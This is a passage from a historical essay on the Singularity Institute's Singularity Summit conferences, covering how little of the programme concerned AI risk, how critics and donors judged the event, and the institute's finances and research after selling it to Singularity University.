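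## Did the conference tie AI risk to a futurism the institute did not share?

To some extent it did. At the last three Summits, only about one talk in fifteen was mainly about AI risk, and more than half had little to do with AI at all. Kurzweil, who expected the singularity to go well, spoke every year. But the institute's name would have linked it to Kurzweil's ideas even without a conference, and no AI researcher or funder seems to have said publicly that the Summit put them off. The clearest sign of harm is that Karnofsky watched two of the institute's famous supporters speak at Summits and concluded that they disagreed with it.

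### How much of the programme was about AI risk?

MIRI lists the talks from all seven Summits, and the table below sorts them by subject. It leaves out welcomes, introductions, panel discussions and a 2006 follow-up by Kurzweil. A talk counts under AI risk if it was mainly about the danger from advanced AI or how to make such AI turn out well for people. It counts under AI in general if it was about building, measuring or predicting machine intelligence, about computing, or about the singularity as a whole. All other talks are in the last column.

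For many talks the title is the only evidence, so doubtful ones are counted in the column closer to the institute's mission. For example, David Brin's 2011 talk, "So you want to make gods. Now why would that bother anybody?", counts as AI risk, and Aubrey de Grey's comparison of the singularity with progress against ageing counts as AI.

| Year | Talks counted | AI risk | AI in general | Other subjects |
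|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2007 | 20 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| 2008 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 2009 | 27 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 2010 | 20 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 2011 | 24 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 2012 | 16 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| All years | 133 | 18 | 70 | 45 |

The Summit moved far away from AI risk, which was the subject of 10 of 31 talks in the first two years but only 4 of 60 in the last three. Talks on subjects outside AI rose from 3 to 32 between the same periods. Someone else would sort a few talks differently, but they would have to count sixteen more as AI risk talks for the share in the last three years to match that of the first two. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, a LessWrong post, covers the years up to 2011 and differs from MIRI's list by only a few sessions.

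The institute's announcements had also grown broader over these years and, judging by the count, they described the programme accurately. Money may be part of the reason. The free Summit at Stanford and the $50 one that followed it had the largest shares of talks on AI risk. Once tickets cost several hundred dollars, the institute had more reason to book speakers whom a general audience would pay to hear.

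The 2007 programme came closest to the institute's own subject. Yudkowsky spoke on the challenge of Friendly AI, and Omohundro on the goals self-improving machines would have. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) expected machine minds greater than human ones within fifty years and discussed how to stop them from threatening everyone else. The 2008 programme had no talk on AI risk. The closest was one on robots and unemployment, and MIRI lists nothing by Yudkowsky for that year.

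The 2009 Summit partly returned to the institute's concerns. Salamon opened it with a talk on shaping the intelligence explosion, so the audience heard the institute's argument first. But the second morning began with short talks that a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine about technology and society, found "pretty peripheral to the Singularity" and skipped.

The institute's own speakers also left AI risk aside. In 2010 Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, gave a talk called "Simplified humanism and positive futurism", and Vassar, its president, gave one called "The Darwinian method", though both could presumably have spoken on anything they liked. The only talk that year with Friendly AI in its title was by David Hanson, who makes lifelike robots and argued that characters were the key to Friendly AI.

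In 2012 Muehlhauser gave the one talk that was mainly about AI risk, on the singularity's "promise and peril", but the peril was not necessarily what reached a wider public. 33rd Square's *Luke Muehlhauser Discusses The Singularity And Super-Human AI* (2012) presented the talk as a reply to people who think that machines can never surpass humans, and who he said would end up "on the wrong side of history". A reader could agree that machines can surpass humans and still look forward to it.

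Three other speakers in 2012 came close to the subject. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and which also studied AI risk. In his talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence. He found no sign that experts predicted differently from anyone else, and about a third of the predictions put the event 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. His main advice was to be far less certain.

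Armstrong then turned to the claim that highly intelligent AIs will generally behave dangerously, which he named after Omohundro and Yudkowsky. He called it a massive oversimplification and narrowed it to say that many designs could be dangerous in unexpected ways. He concluded that anyone building such an AI should first convince moderate sceptics that it is safe, and asked why they were going ahead if they could not. A cautious outsider could accept this version of the institute's case, but it was a short passage in a talk about forecasting.

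In *Why Now?*, Tallinn (2012) told the audience a story about Fred, a programmer who learns from the television news that an intelligence explosion is coming and that programmers will decide how it ends. In some outcomes, everyone dies. But Tallinn used the story mainly to ask why anyone should happen to be alive at such an unusual moment. He answered that future superintelligences may run huge numbers of simulations of this period, and that we may be living in one.

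The novelist Vernor Vinge was more hopeful. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) discussed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence and thought that the internet and its users together had a good chance of getting there first. People would still be part of that system, so he expected them to be well placed to guide the other routes safely. He mentioned the threats that the institute was "dedicated to thinking about" only when an audience member asked about risks.

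Counting all three as AI risk would raise the 2012 total to 4 of 16. That is still below the share in 2006 or 2007, and an attendee would have had to piece the argument together from several talks.

The table also leaves out conversations between sessions. After the 2012 Summit, Muehlhauser praised its "killer lobby scene" in MIRI's newsletter and wrote that the institute had left more time for mingling than before. Someone who heard little about AI risk in the talks might have heard a lot about it in these conversations. But the institute had only seven staff at the end of 2011, so they can't have spoken for long with most of the more than 600 people in the audience.

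### What Kurzweil and Thiel told the audience

Kurzweil closed the first day of the 2009 Summit. The New Atlantis (2009) called him the "most revered speaker" and reported that he ran twenty minutes over on a day when everyone else kept to time. It compared him to a king coming down after a play to pass judgement on it. MIRI's list includes Kurzweil ten times in seven years and Yudkowsky nine times, counting shared sessions, so the institute didn't hide its own founder. But Kurzweil appears every year, and Yudkowsky is absent in 2008 and 2012.

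Karnofsky, who had watched Kurzweil at the Summits, understood him to think that AI safety depended on transparency and strong institutions, whereas the institute thought it depended on solving the problem of Friendly AI before anyone built a superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about speed. If AI improves gradually over decades, people can notice when a system goes wrong, argue about it in public and pass laws. If it goes from human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, they would have no time to do so, and the outcome would depend on the goals the designers had already given it.

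The Summit included critics of Kurzweil's kind of forecasting. In 2012 Armstrong distinguished predicting "grind", meaning work that will get done if enough people keep at it, from predicting insight. Progress in computer chips is fairly predictable because it comes from grind. But nobody knows when researchers will have the ideas needed to make a fast computer intelligent, and Armstrong said that forecasts based on chips alone leave those ideas out. Kurzweil had spoken at the same Summit, and a careful listener could have noticed the conflict, although Armstrong did not name him when he made this point.

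Thiel worried that progress was too slow. According to *Singularity Summit Coverage*, a report by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he asked the audience at the 2009 Summit which of seven threats to humanity was the greatest. The threats included unfriendly robots and the singularity not happening soon enough. The reporter, a keen follower of the subject, raised a hand for the latter "with all seriousness", which was nearly the opposite of the institute's fear.

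The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the hall that more people lined up to question Thiel than any earlier speaker, including Kurzweil. He told one of them that the government had no role to play in innovation. He included unfriendly robots among his threats, and someone can consistently want faster progress in energy and medicine while wanting great care with AI. But applying his general enthusiasm for speed to AI would leave researchers less time to solve the institute's problem.

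On a panel later that day, reported in The New Atlantis (2009), Vassar asked Thiel and Yudkowsky when each had realised that he wanted to change the world. Thiel answered that once he had found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board with it and "save the world". Yudkowsky replied that after seeing the problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". By saving the world, Thiel meant taking part in the singularity, while Yudkowsky meant preventing a disaster.

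### What reporters took from it

Much of the press coverage followed the optimists. In *Machine Intelligence*, published in Forbes, Myers (2009) called the speakers "tech soothsayers" and wrote that futurists see the singularity as the time when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence", which is Kurzweil's view. Three years later, Mic's *Human Immortality* reported that the speakers saw an inevitable future in which "everyone lives forever, poverty and violence are relics of the past". It included one line about friendly AI as the key to saving the world, among remarks about re-engineering the genome and not dying.

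The institute had encouraged this kind of coverage. The notice for the same Summit in Boing Boing, *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14* (2012), advertised "cutting-edge technologies" such as robotics and regenerative medicine and did not mention any danger. A journalist who came to learn about those technologies would have found plenty of material at the Summit.

Journalists could find the argument about AI risk if they knew to look for it. In *Singularity Summit Postscript*, his report for Reason, Bailey (2009) explained that the institute existed to make super-smart AIs friendly. He wrote that it worried these AIs might come to see people as "annoying organic matter" more useful as computing material. He took this from both Salamon's opening talk and the institute's general purpose. But he had covered the 2007 Summit, so he knew the institute better than most reporters did.

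### Karnofsky and the missing endorsements

Karnofsky made the most careful criticism of the famous speakers. By February 2011 he accepted the danger but doubted that the institute's work would help. Since he knew little about AI research, he looked at how better-informed people behaved. Most of the famous ones seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, and most of the people he knew personally who were best placed to judge those arguments disagreed with them for the same reasons he did. He told the staff that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with them through events such as the Summit, but "few explicitly endorse your mission".

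He was right to give a speaking engagement little weight. Speakers risk little by accepting an invitation, and someone who thinks the institute is completely wrong about AI can still give a talk in New York on regenerative medicine. Speakers who publicly endorse a strange charity risk some of their own reputation, so outsiders can learn much more from an endorsement.

The staff answered that Thiel and Tallinn endorsed them and that Google had hired a friend of their community for its artificial general intelligence team. They didn't mention Chalmers, whose paper had appeared the year before, although he was the best example of a speaker who had engaged with the argument in detail. They agreed that they needed more prestigious affiliations and said they were working on it.

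Fifteen months later Karnofsky had not changed his mind. In the passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, he wrote that people had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive supporters. He had seen no public statement from either man agreeing with the institute's specific views, and from watching them at Summits he thought they disagreed. He suspected they might support the institute because of the Summit, or to increase interest in ambitious technology, rather than because they cared about Friendly AI as much as it did.

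Thiel's 2007 interview with Reason fits this reading. He had praised the institute's people and called their problem important, but had not said their approach would solve it. Tallinn's support is harder to reconcile with this reading, because he had checked the arguments himself and explicitly backed the institute. Karnofsky had spoken to him in May 2011, yet this passage of the critique does not discuss him.

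Karnofsky added that he agreed with what he had heard Thiel and Kurzweil say on these topics. He had heard them speak at the institute's own conference and found their views more convincing than the institute's, so its association with optimists did not embarrass him. If the institute had held a smaller conference with only its own researchers, he would have had less reason to think that its best-known backers disagreed with it.

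Kurzweil had already set out his views in books, which a diligent charity evaluator would probably have looked up, so the conference did not cause that disagreement. The Summit made the difference easier to see, which was bad for the institute's fundraising but good for anyone trying to judge the institute accurately. Karnofsky also wrote that clear statements of support would change his view only "somewhat". He had many other complaints, including weak arguments, few publications, overconfidence and the 2009 theft. He probably would not have recommended the institute even if Kurzweil had never spoken at the Summit.

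The Summit did little to persuade Karnofsky either. When he announced in June 2010 that he would attend, he wrote on GiveWell's blog that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion" of AI's risks. That August's programme had one talk on AI risk. Twelve days after the Summit ended, he commented under the same post that he had still not heard an idea for directly reducing the risk of human extinction that he expected to make a worthwhile difference. He also thought most people who rejected the cause were too dismissive, so he remained open to being persuaded.

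### The case for a mainstream conference

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (July 2012), Muehlhauser defended the "mainstream-aimed" Summit as one of the institute's effective ways of finding people, alongside Yudkowsky's rationality essays and Harry Potter story. If the aim was to find people who would never have visited the institute's website, an optimistic programme on many subjects had an advantage, because people already worried about AI could discover the institute without a conference.

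Karnofsky replied that he had enjoyed all three but did not find them "sufficient for the purpose at hand", which was to show that donors could trust the institute with a very broad mission. He argued that donors could easily judge an organisation that only studied how to give an AI provably safe goals, because they could set clear expectations and compare it with anyone else doing the same work. An organisation that meant to reduce AI risk by any means, including building a community, had to be impressive in general. By his reasoning, every activity outside the core research made the institute harder to evaluate and raised the standard it had to meet, though he was not saying that the Summit did harm.

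The outside supporter who reviewed the institute's tax filings had hoped that press coverage would make the institute's ideas familiar enough for experts to work on without fear. In *SIAI*, he based this hope on Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock", which measures how far an idea is from what a listener is used to. An idea one level up produces enthusiasm, three levels up frightens people, and four levels up "can get you burned at the stake".

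On this view, the robots and the longevity research were useful because they gave listeners an easier idea to accept first. That works only if listeners then accept the harder one. Reading Mic's report would have made someone more familiar with immortality, but there is no obvious reason that would make them more willing to believe that AI could kill everyone. It might make them less willing if they saw both ideas as science fiction. The reviewer's argument fits the early Summits better than the later ones, because a larger share of the early talks were about AI risk.

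### Supporters who thought it was off-topic

Some of the institute's own supporters were more critical. Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that the Summit had been "always off-topic" for it, and closer in spirit to Singularity University. Speakers talked about whatever technology interested them. He wrote that even the institute's representatives often strayed from the intelligence explosion into rationality or the scientific process, and the 2010 talk titles support his account. He described the Summit as the institute's main publicity tool, which gathered "geek heroes" to lend it their "tacit endorsement".

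"Always" is too strong, since about a third of the talks in the first two years were on AI risk and nearly all the rest were on AI or the singularity. But Fox's description did fit the recent Summits when he wrote it in 2013. His phrase about tacit endorsement also matches Karnofsky's complaint almost exactly, but Fox seems to have thought the endorsement had some value, since he said it supported the institute's seriousness, "if not its views".

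The two may both be right about different audiences. A student who sees that Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman are speaking may decide that the host can't be a cult, and then read its papers. A professional evaluator will notice that neither speaker has said anything about Friendly AI. The institute needed to convince both kinds of people, and famous speakers helped much more with people like the student.

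In a comment under Fox's essay, the past donor who was glad to see the Summit go objected to giving stage time to people who "didn't really agree with us". The complaint is reasonable from someone whose gifts were meant for work on AI risk, but it would make a bad rule for a public conference, because an event where every speaker already agrees with the host persuades few outsiders. The institute could have invited critics to argue about AI risk directly. But many of the speakers who did not share its views talked about other subjects, so the audience heard neither the institute's case nor a good argument against it.

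### Is there evidence of lasting harm?

No AI researcher or funder appears to have said that the Summit damaged the reputation of AI risk, and many established AI researchers, including Peter Norvig, Rodney Brooks and Sebastian Thrun, accepted invitations despite the word "singularity" in its name. This is weak evidence that the Summit did no damage, because researchers who found the conference embarrassing would have declined to come, and few people write about invitations they turned down.

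Muehlhauser admitted in his 2012 reply that the institute had "concentrated some bad reputation" which a new organisation could start without, but he did not blame the Summit for it. Elsewhere in the reply, he listed AI risk's resemblance to science fiction and apocalyptic religion among the things that made the work difficult. An institute with a plainer name and no conference would have faced that problem too, because it would still have been warning people that AI might end the world.

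The discussions around Karnofsky's critique point to other causes as well. One reader who thought the institute a poor choice for donors cited the stolen money and the short list of publications. This reader also thought that gaining credibility from "a few big names" was probably a bad idea, the closest anyone in the thread came to criticising the Summit. Another reader, in a separate discussion, suspected that Karnofsky was reluctant to link effective charity with a belief in near-inevitable doom. If so, the institute's own message was the source of embarrassment, and Kurzweil's optimism may have made that message easier to accept.

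The Future of Humanity Institute also studied AI risk, and three of its researchers spoke at Summits: Bostrom in 2006, Anders Sandberg in 2009 and Armstrong in 2012. Muehlhauser still described it as the organisation that could bring credibility to the subject, because it belonged to Oxford and published many papers and books. Speaking at the Summit evidently had not ruined its reputation. Organising a conference ties a group to it more closely than giving an occasional talk does, so the Summit may still have hurt the Singularity Institute's reputation. But the comparison suggests that a university post and a good publication record mattered much more than whom a researcher appeared with at a weekend conference.

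In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that both the race to build artificial general intelligence and much of the alarm about it came from a group of related movements, including transhumanism and what they call singularitarianism. Their argument is about shared ideas and people, and some of those connections go back to the 1990s. They could have made much the same case without the Summits, although seven years of programmes with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky on the same stage make it easier to illustrate.

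The institute's name also makes it hard to blame the conference. The founders called their charity the Singularity Institute in 2000, five years before Kurzweil's book and eight years before Singularity University. People later confused the two organizations. Fox knew graduates of Singularity University who would say that they had been "at Singularity last week". One commenter who had followed the field for years found the distinctions confusing until reading Fox's essay. The institute dropped the name soon after it sold the Summit, but by then it had used the word "Singularity", which most people had learned from Kurzweil, for more than twelve years.

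The institute also tied itself to Kurzweil more formally by listing him as a board member from about 2007 to 2010. According to someone in the thread who had seen the board's minutes, Kurzweil did not know about it for most of that time because of a miscommunication with Emerson. The listing would have misled anyone who checked the institute's leadership to find out what it believed, even if they had never heard of the Summit.

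The conference probably added to the confusion mainly by making the institute better known. Without it, the institute, a small charity with an odd name, would have attracted far less press, and most of the people who came to associate it with immortality would never have heard of it. Some AI researchers might then have first met the argument about AI risk in a paper by Bostrom or Chalmers, with no earlier impression to overcome. But Chalmers wrote his paper because he was invited to the Summit, so without the conference it might have appeared later.

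## Why did the institute sell the conference, and how did it fare without it?

The institute sold the Summit because Singularity University offered to buy it when the institute wanted to do more research. Without the offer, it would have kept the conference. Donations held up afterwards, although one gift of cryptocurrency accounts for much of the total in 2013. But the institute took longer to find researchers than it had led donors to expect. Its later growth is weak evidence about the Summit's value to the institute because so much else changed in the next few years.

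### How the sale came about

Singularity University approached the institute in late 2011, around the time Muehlhauser took charge. In the outreach section of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute decided in mid-2012 to negotiate and, provisionally, to cut back its outreach. The cut depended on the deal, and if the deal had failed, the institute would have kept running the Summit.

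The institute's leaders therefore thought they could do more with the money, not that the conference was a waste of time. This helps explain why Muehlhauser, replying to Karnofsky in July 2012, praised the Summit as a way of finding people at about the time he was starting to negotiate its sale. He also had an obvious reason not to criticize something he hoped to sell. Even before the offer, in August 2011, he had told LessWrong readers that the institute might spin the Summit off at some point.

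The deal closed in December 2012. Singularity University announced that it had bought the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org domain. The institute would change its name and help produce some of the later Summits. Singularity University planned to expand the conference to cover the subjects taught there, including AI, energy, medicine, nanotechnology and design. Muehlhauser can't have expected AI risk to get a larger share of that programme than it had under the institute.

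By then the institute was also losing the people who knew how to run the event. Vassar had left a year earlier. Willey moved to Michigan at the end of 2012, and MIRI gave both the move and the sale as reasons why she would not be working there in 2013. Nobody mentioned these departures as a motive for selling, but without the sale the institute would have needed a new organiser for the next Summit. The sale also freed less staff time than one might expect, because the person who had spent the most time on the conference left too.

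Singularity University held no Summit in 2013 and had not scheduled another when Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) early the next year. The institute could do little about this, since scheduling was now the buyer's decision. But it may not have minded much, as Muehlhauser wrote in the review's fundraising section that it had no plans to sell tickets to a new conference of its own. Singularity University may have wanted the name more than the event. Muehlhauser described the purchase as giving it "a key asset in the singularity brand space".

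### How much did the institute get?

Neither side announced a price, and Muehlhauser called it only "a sizable chunk of funding", but the institute's tax returns give a rough idea. ProPublica's summaries of them list zero for sales of assets in 2010 and 2011, $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. The summaries don't show what the institute sold. But its net assets at the end of 2011 were only $430,443, and it is hard to see what besides the conference it could have sold at such a gain in 2012.

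The 2013 figure is harder to interpret because that year Jed McCaleb, the developer of the Ripple payment system, gave the institute about $525,000 in XRP, a cryptocurrency. By late March 2014 the institute had sold roughly a quarter of it for about $227,000. That quarter had been worth about $131,000 when McCaleb gave it, so the gain was about $96,000. The line seems to record gains and losses rather than the full sale price, since it is negative in 2014. Even if all those sales happened in 2013, about $270,000 of that year's gain came from something else, most likely a second payment for the Summit.

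On this reading, the institute received between $600,000 and $700,000 in all. If the 2013 gain was unrelated to the Summit, the price was closer to $330,000. These figures are inferences from one line of a tax return, and could be checked against the independent accountant's reviews for 2012 and 2013, which MIRI lists with its returns.

Even the lower figure was as much as the Summit would have earned in 22 years at a surplus of $15,000 a year, before counting any staff time. The institute finished 2012 with a surplus of $319,847, but would have made a small loss without the gain from selling assets.

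Muehlhauser gave Vassar much of the credit. In January 2013 he called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", in which a start-up's founders sell it for a profit. The comparison is fair financially, but while profit can be enough for a founder, the institute benefited only if it did more about AI risk with the money than it would have done by running more Summits.

The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. It told donors that the fund did not support its daily operations, partly to explain why it still needed donations. It is hard to tell what the fund achieved. Muehlhauser later credited McCaleb's gift with allowing the research programme to grow sooner than he had planned, and did not mention the fund.

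### Was the mission accomplished?

After the sale, Muehlhauser explained the institute's reasons in its December newsletter. He wrote that it had spent twelve years building a community of supporters and a pool of potential researchers, and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He added that qualified researchers were available "if we can afford to hire them". MIRI's winter appeal said there were many of them.

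Some of this may have been justification after the fact, since Singularity University had approached the institute a year earlier. But the institute began to act on this reasoning before the sale closed, so it was probably more than an excuse for selling. In November 2012, a month after the last Summit, it brought Yudkowsky and three mathematically trained colleagues together for a week to work on one problem in Friendly AI, mainly to learn how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The participants estimated that they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers.

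The offer came before Karnofsky complained in May 2012 that the institute spent too little time on research, and Muehlhauser did not mention the complaint when he explained the sale. The complaint may still have made the offer more attractive.

The institute had told donors that the pool of available researchers was large enough and only money was missing, but that claim did not hold up well. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had started 2014, a year after making the claim, with "very few people available to do the work" and one full-time technical researcher. It spent most of that year's research effort on attracting more researchers.

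Muehlhauser said that the research programme had grown more slowly than he had hoped, and blamed a shortage of staff to run new recruitment efforts. Money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The institute took in $1.02 million more than it spent in 2013 and ended the year with net assets of $1.78 million, enough for two and a half more years at the same rate of spending. Part of that was cryptocurrency that might have lost its value, and the institute presumably wanted a reserve, but it could still have afforded several more salaries.

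There was already a hint of this in the winter appeal, where the institute promised to "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent" to launch a Friendly AI team, which evidently did not exist yet. Perhaps Muehlhauser used "qualified researchers" to mean people who could write about AI risk, such as Kaj Sotala, whom the institute had hired in 2012. The movement had produced some of those but far fewer mathematicians ready to work on Friendly AI full time, and there is no sign that an eighth Summit would have helped the institute find more.

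### The new name

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It said it had agreed to do so as part of the sale, to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It then did some market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that a general name was safer because an organisation's work can change. MIRI also pointed to university centres with similarly plain names and said the new name suited its shift towards technical research.

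The institute gave up its old name because the buyer wanted the brand, though it said its staff and supporters had good associations with the name. Timelines Wiki presents the change as a move away from "broader technological futurism", which fairly describes the result but isn't the reason the institute gave. The researchers' remarks do suggest that a name can put people off, but they were talking about names that sound like a cause and may not have had "Singularity" in mind.

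The institute lost little web traffic by giving up the word "singularity." Its new website averaged 28,613 visitors a month in 2013. Singularity.org had averaged 14,843 in the eight months before, even though a Summit took place in that period. Free advertising from Google may account for some of the increase.

### Did donations fall?

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Spending | Salaries | Research output |
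|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $320,630 | – |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $428,321 | 11 publications |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $301,389 | 10 technical papers and reports, 7 of them very short |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $438,337 | 14 technical papers and reports, 5 strategy papers |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $628,510 | – |

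The money figures come from the tax returns on ProPublica, and the research counts come from the institute's own reviews. Most of the apparent sharp drop in revenue in 2014 is due to a change in the institute's accounting method. Its own financial statements show revenue of about $1.63 million that year, according to the full return reproduced on the charity data site Civic Intelligence.

Contributions rose by 32% in 2013, the first year without a Summit, but without McCaleb's $525,000 they fell by about a fifth, to roughly $804,000. The institute preferred to count from March to March, because donations to its winter drives often arrive as late as February. By that count, giving rose by about 75%. Without McCaleb, it rose by around a sixth, from roughly $900,000 to about $1,045,000. Whether giving rose or fell without his money therefore depends on which twelve months are counted, but neither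 count looks like a collapse.

The first appeal after the sale started slowly. The institute had asked for $115,000 by 5 January 2013, which other donors would match. Its January newsletter reported $93,000 raised and gave the deadline as 20 January. By 2014, contributions were above the 2012 level even excluding McCaleb's. The summer 2015 drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors. Soares (2015), who had by then succeeded Muehlhauser, called it the institute's biggest fundraiser so far.

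Muehlhauser warned against reading too much into comparisons with earlier years. Some supporters used to donate less, or nothing, because they had bought Summit tickets, so contributions could have risen in 2013 without any growth in support. But the 2012 total also included gifts meant for rationality training, and some of those donors moved to CFAR as planned, which would have lowered the 2013 total. Given the loss of these donors, the institute did fairly well.

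If the conference had been an important source of donors, the effect of losing it would also have appeared slowly, as a shortage of new ones. Someone who first gave after the 2010 Summit could easily have kept giving until 2015. The institute reported strong growth in new donors in 2014, but this came mostly from small gifts during a one-day local fundraiser, which would not replace the support of donors like Thiel or Tallinn.

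A small survey is more useful here than the totals. The institute asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, and about 35 people answered. Twenty-one named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four named his Harry Potter story. That leaves about ten for every other source, including friends, the institute's website and the Summit. So at most three in ten of these donors, and probably fewer, first came across the institute through the conference. The survey missed anyone who had stopped giving by 2013, perhaps because the Summit had gone, and a first contact is not always what persuades someone to give. But it is the only such count from these years, and it agrees with the scattered cases from before the sale.

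About half of those who answered also said they were excited by the new focus on technical research. A longstanding donor who had just sent $10,000 commented on the winter appeal that MIRI (2013) posted to LessWrong, writing that they were "much happier" with the institute than ever before, though again these were all people who had stayed.

### What the institute did instead

The institute's research changed more in kind than in quantity. It counted 11 publications in 2012, when it also ran a Summit, and 10 technical papers and reports in 2013, when it didn't. Seven of those ten were unusually short reports from a single workshop that December. Output rose in 2014, after the institute hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in April. By then most of the papers were mathematical. One of the 2013 papers is about an AI that relies on proofs and has to decide whether to trust a more capable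 successor it designs. This problem is a formal version of the institute's old worry about keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself.

Much of the other work in 2014 was a new kind of recruitment. The institute published an agenda of open problems and a study guide, and it helped mathematicians and computer scientists set up local groups, called MIRIx, to work on the problems. By early 2015 there were 14 groups, and around 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. That was about a seventh of the audience at the last Summit, but these people had come to do mathematics, and the institute was soon paying some of the most productive for part-time research. By March 2015 it had four full-time technical researchers.

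In 2014, after selling the conference, the institute still recorded less than half of its spending, $418,511, under its programmes. More went to management, including almost all of the rent and $107,971 in legal fees. The institute had only eight employees, and small charities often have lopsided accounts like these, but they suggest that the Summit had not been the only thing keeping donors' money from research.

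The institute's direct outreach shrank greatly. In 2013 it held two events for 65 to 75 people each, most of them close friends of the institute, and neither produced a major press story. Muehlhauser also spoke to general audiences at Stanford, Oxford and three technology companies, reaching a total of about 145 people by his estimate. He had seen no specific sign that these talks helped, though he admitted it was early to expect one. Talks to about 50 people at a meeting on effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career, did lead to some donations. The newsletter gained about 900 subscribers over the year, so the institute did not lose its existing audience.

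He concluded from this that people who knew nothing of effective altruism, rationality or global catastrophes were too many steps away from the argument about AI for a talk to take them through it. He did not apply this to the Summit by name, but it counts against the Summit. Yudkowsky's earliest appeals had attracted people with an "interest in future technology", who mostly answered his arguments with loose associations of their own. The essays and the Harry Potter story attracted people who wanted to reason better, and they were more likely to do something useful. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had got involved, the Harry Potter story was the most common first contact and Yudkowsky's essays came second. A conference with talks on robotics and longer lifespans surely drew more people interested in future technology than people who wanted to reason better.

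He had just led the institute away from conferences, so he had some incentive to conclude that it had chosen well. He was also judging small talks, and a weekend with famous speakers may work differently. But he looked for evidence in both directions, which the institute had rarely done before 2013.

### What else changed

The institute was cutting its own outreach, but Muehlhauser wrote that public outreach on its main concerns had "massively increased", mostly thanks to others. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Muehlhauser called the best available summary of the problem the institute existed to solve. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about advanced AI in the press. Two new organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, also took the subject to the public.

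This makes the years after the sale a poor test of the Summit's value. The institute managed without a public conference while it was getting more publicity than any conference could have brought it, at almost no cost. Nobody else was offering that kind of publicity in 2008, so the institute might have had a much harder time if it had given up the Summit then.

The Summit may also have contributed to some of these efforts. Edge.org's 2015 annual question asked contributors about AI, and in his review of 2014 Muehlhauser named seven who had broadly supported the institute's thinking. Five of them had spoken at Summits: Bostrom, Omohundro, Tallinn, Tegmark and Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky had founded the institute, and at least three of the others had come to the subject in some other way. The conference may have helped them to know one another, but that benefit can't be measured from a list of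 names.

The institute also gained new funders, whose gifts would soon have made an annual surplus from ticket sales too small to matter. McCaleb's gift was larger than the institute's total net assets at the end of 2011. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, gave $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. Donors who had made money in cryptocurrency gave millions more.

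### How people have judged those years since

Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy when it made the first of those grants, four years after he had advised donors against supporting the institute. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once assumed AI experts had good reasons for not worrying and weren't bothering to give them. He had thought one such reason might be the difference between a tool, which only answers questions, and an agent, which acts on its own to reach a goal. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers better, saw how they and others received Bostrom's book, and heard reports from the Future of Life Institute's safety conference in Puerto Rico.

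The conference that helped to persuade him was a meeting of people who worked on AI, whose agreement counted as evidence. At the Summits he had mostly heard famous people who seemed to disagree with their hosts. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting, two years after selling its own conference. The Summit had always scored badly on metrics and quick feedback, and a longer version of his essay, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that he had also reconsidered how much weight to give them when judging a project.

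Later accounts treat the conference briefly. In its write-up of a grant to the institute, Open Philanthropy lists the conference as one of three ways the early institute spread its ideas, along with public writing and influencing intellectuals, but does not say whether this worked. Timelines Wiki connects the Summit with the institute's growing visibility under Emerson. Reviews of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis mention it because of its connection to DeepMind.

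The institute's own history leaves out the Summit. In a strategy update written after he became chief executive in 2023, Malo Bourgon says that from about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mainly tried to establish communities and fields of inquiry, and he gives the rationality community as an example. He also wrote that the institute had mostly done research and "outreach to technical audiences" in the past, which is an odd summary for an organisation that had run a public conference for seven years. He had no reason to hide the Summit, so the most likely explanation is that it no longer seemed important.

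The same update announced that the institute was turning back to the public. It had lost most of its hope that technical research would succeed in time, and now put policy and communication first. The release of ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss the danger, and the staff were surprised by how sensibly non-specialists reacted when they first heard about it. Ten years earlier, Muehlhauser had judged such people too far from the argument to be worth approaching directly. He may well have been right at the time, because audiences in 2013 had never used a machine that could hold a conversation.
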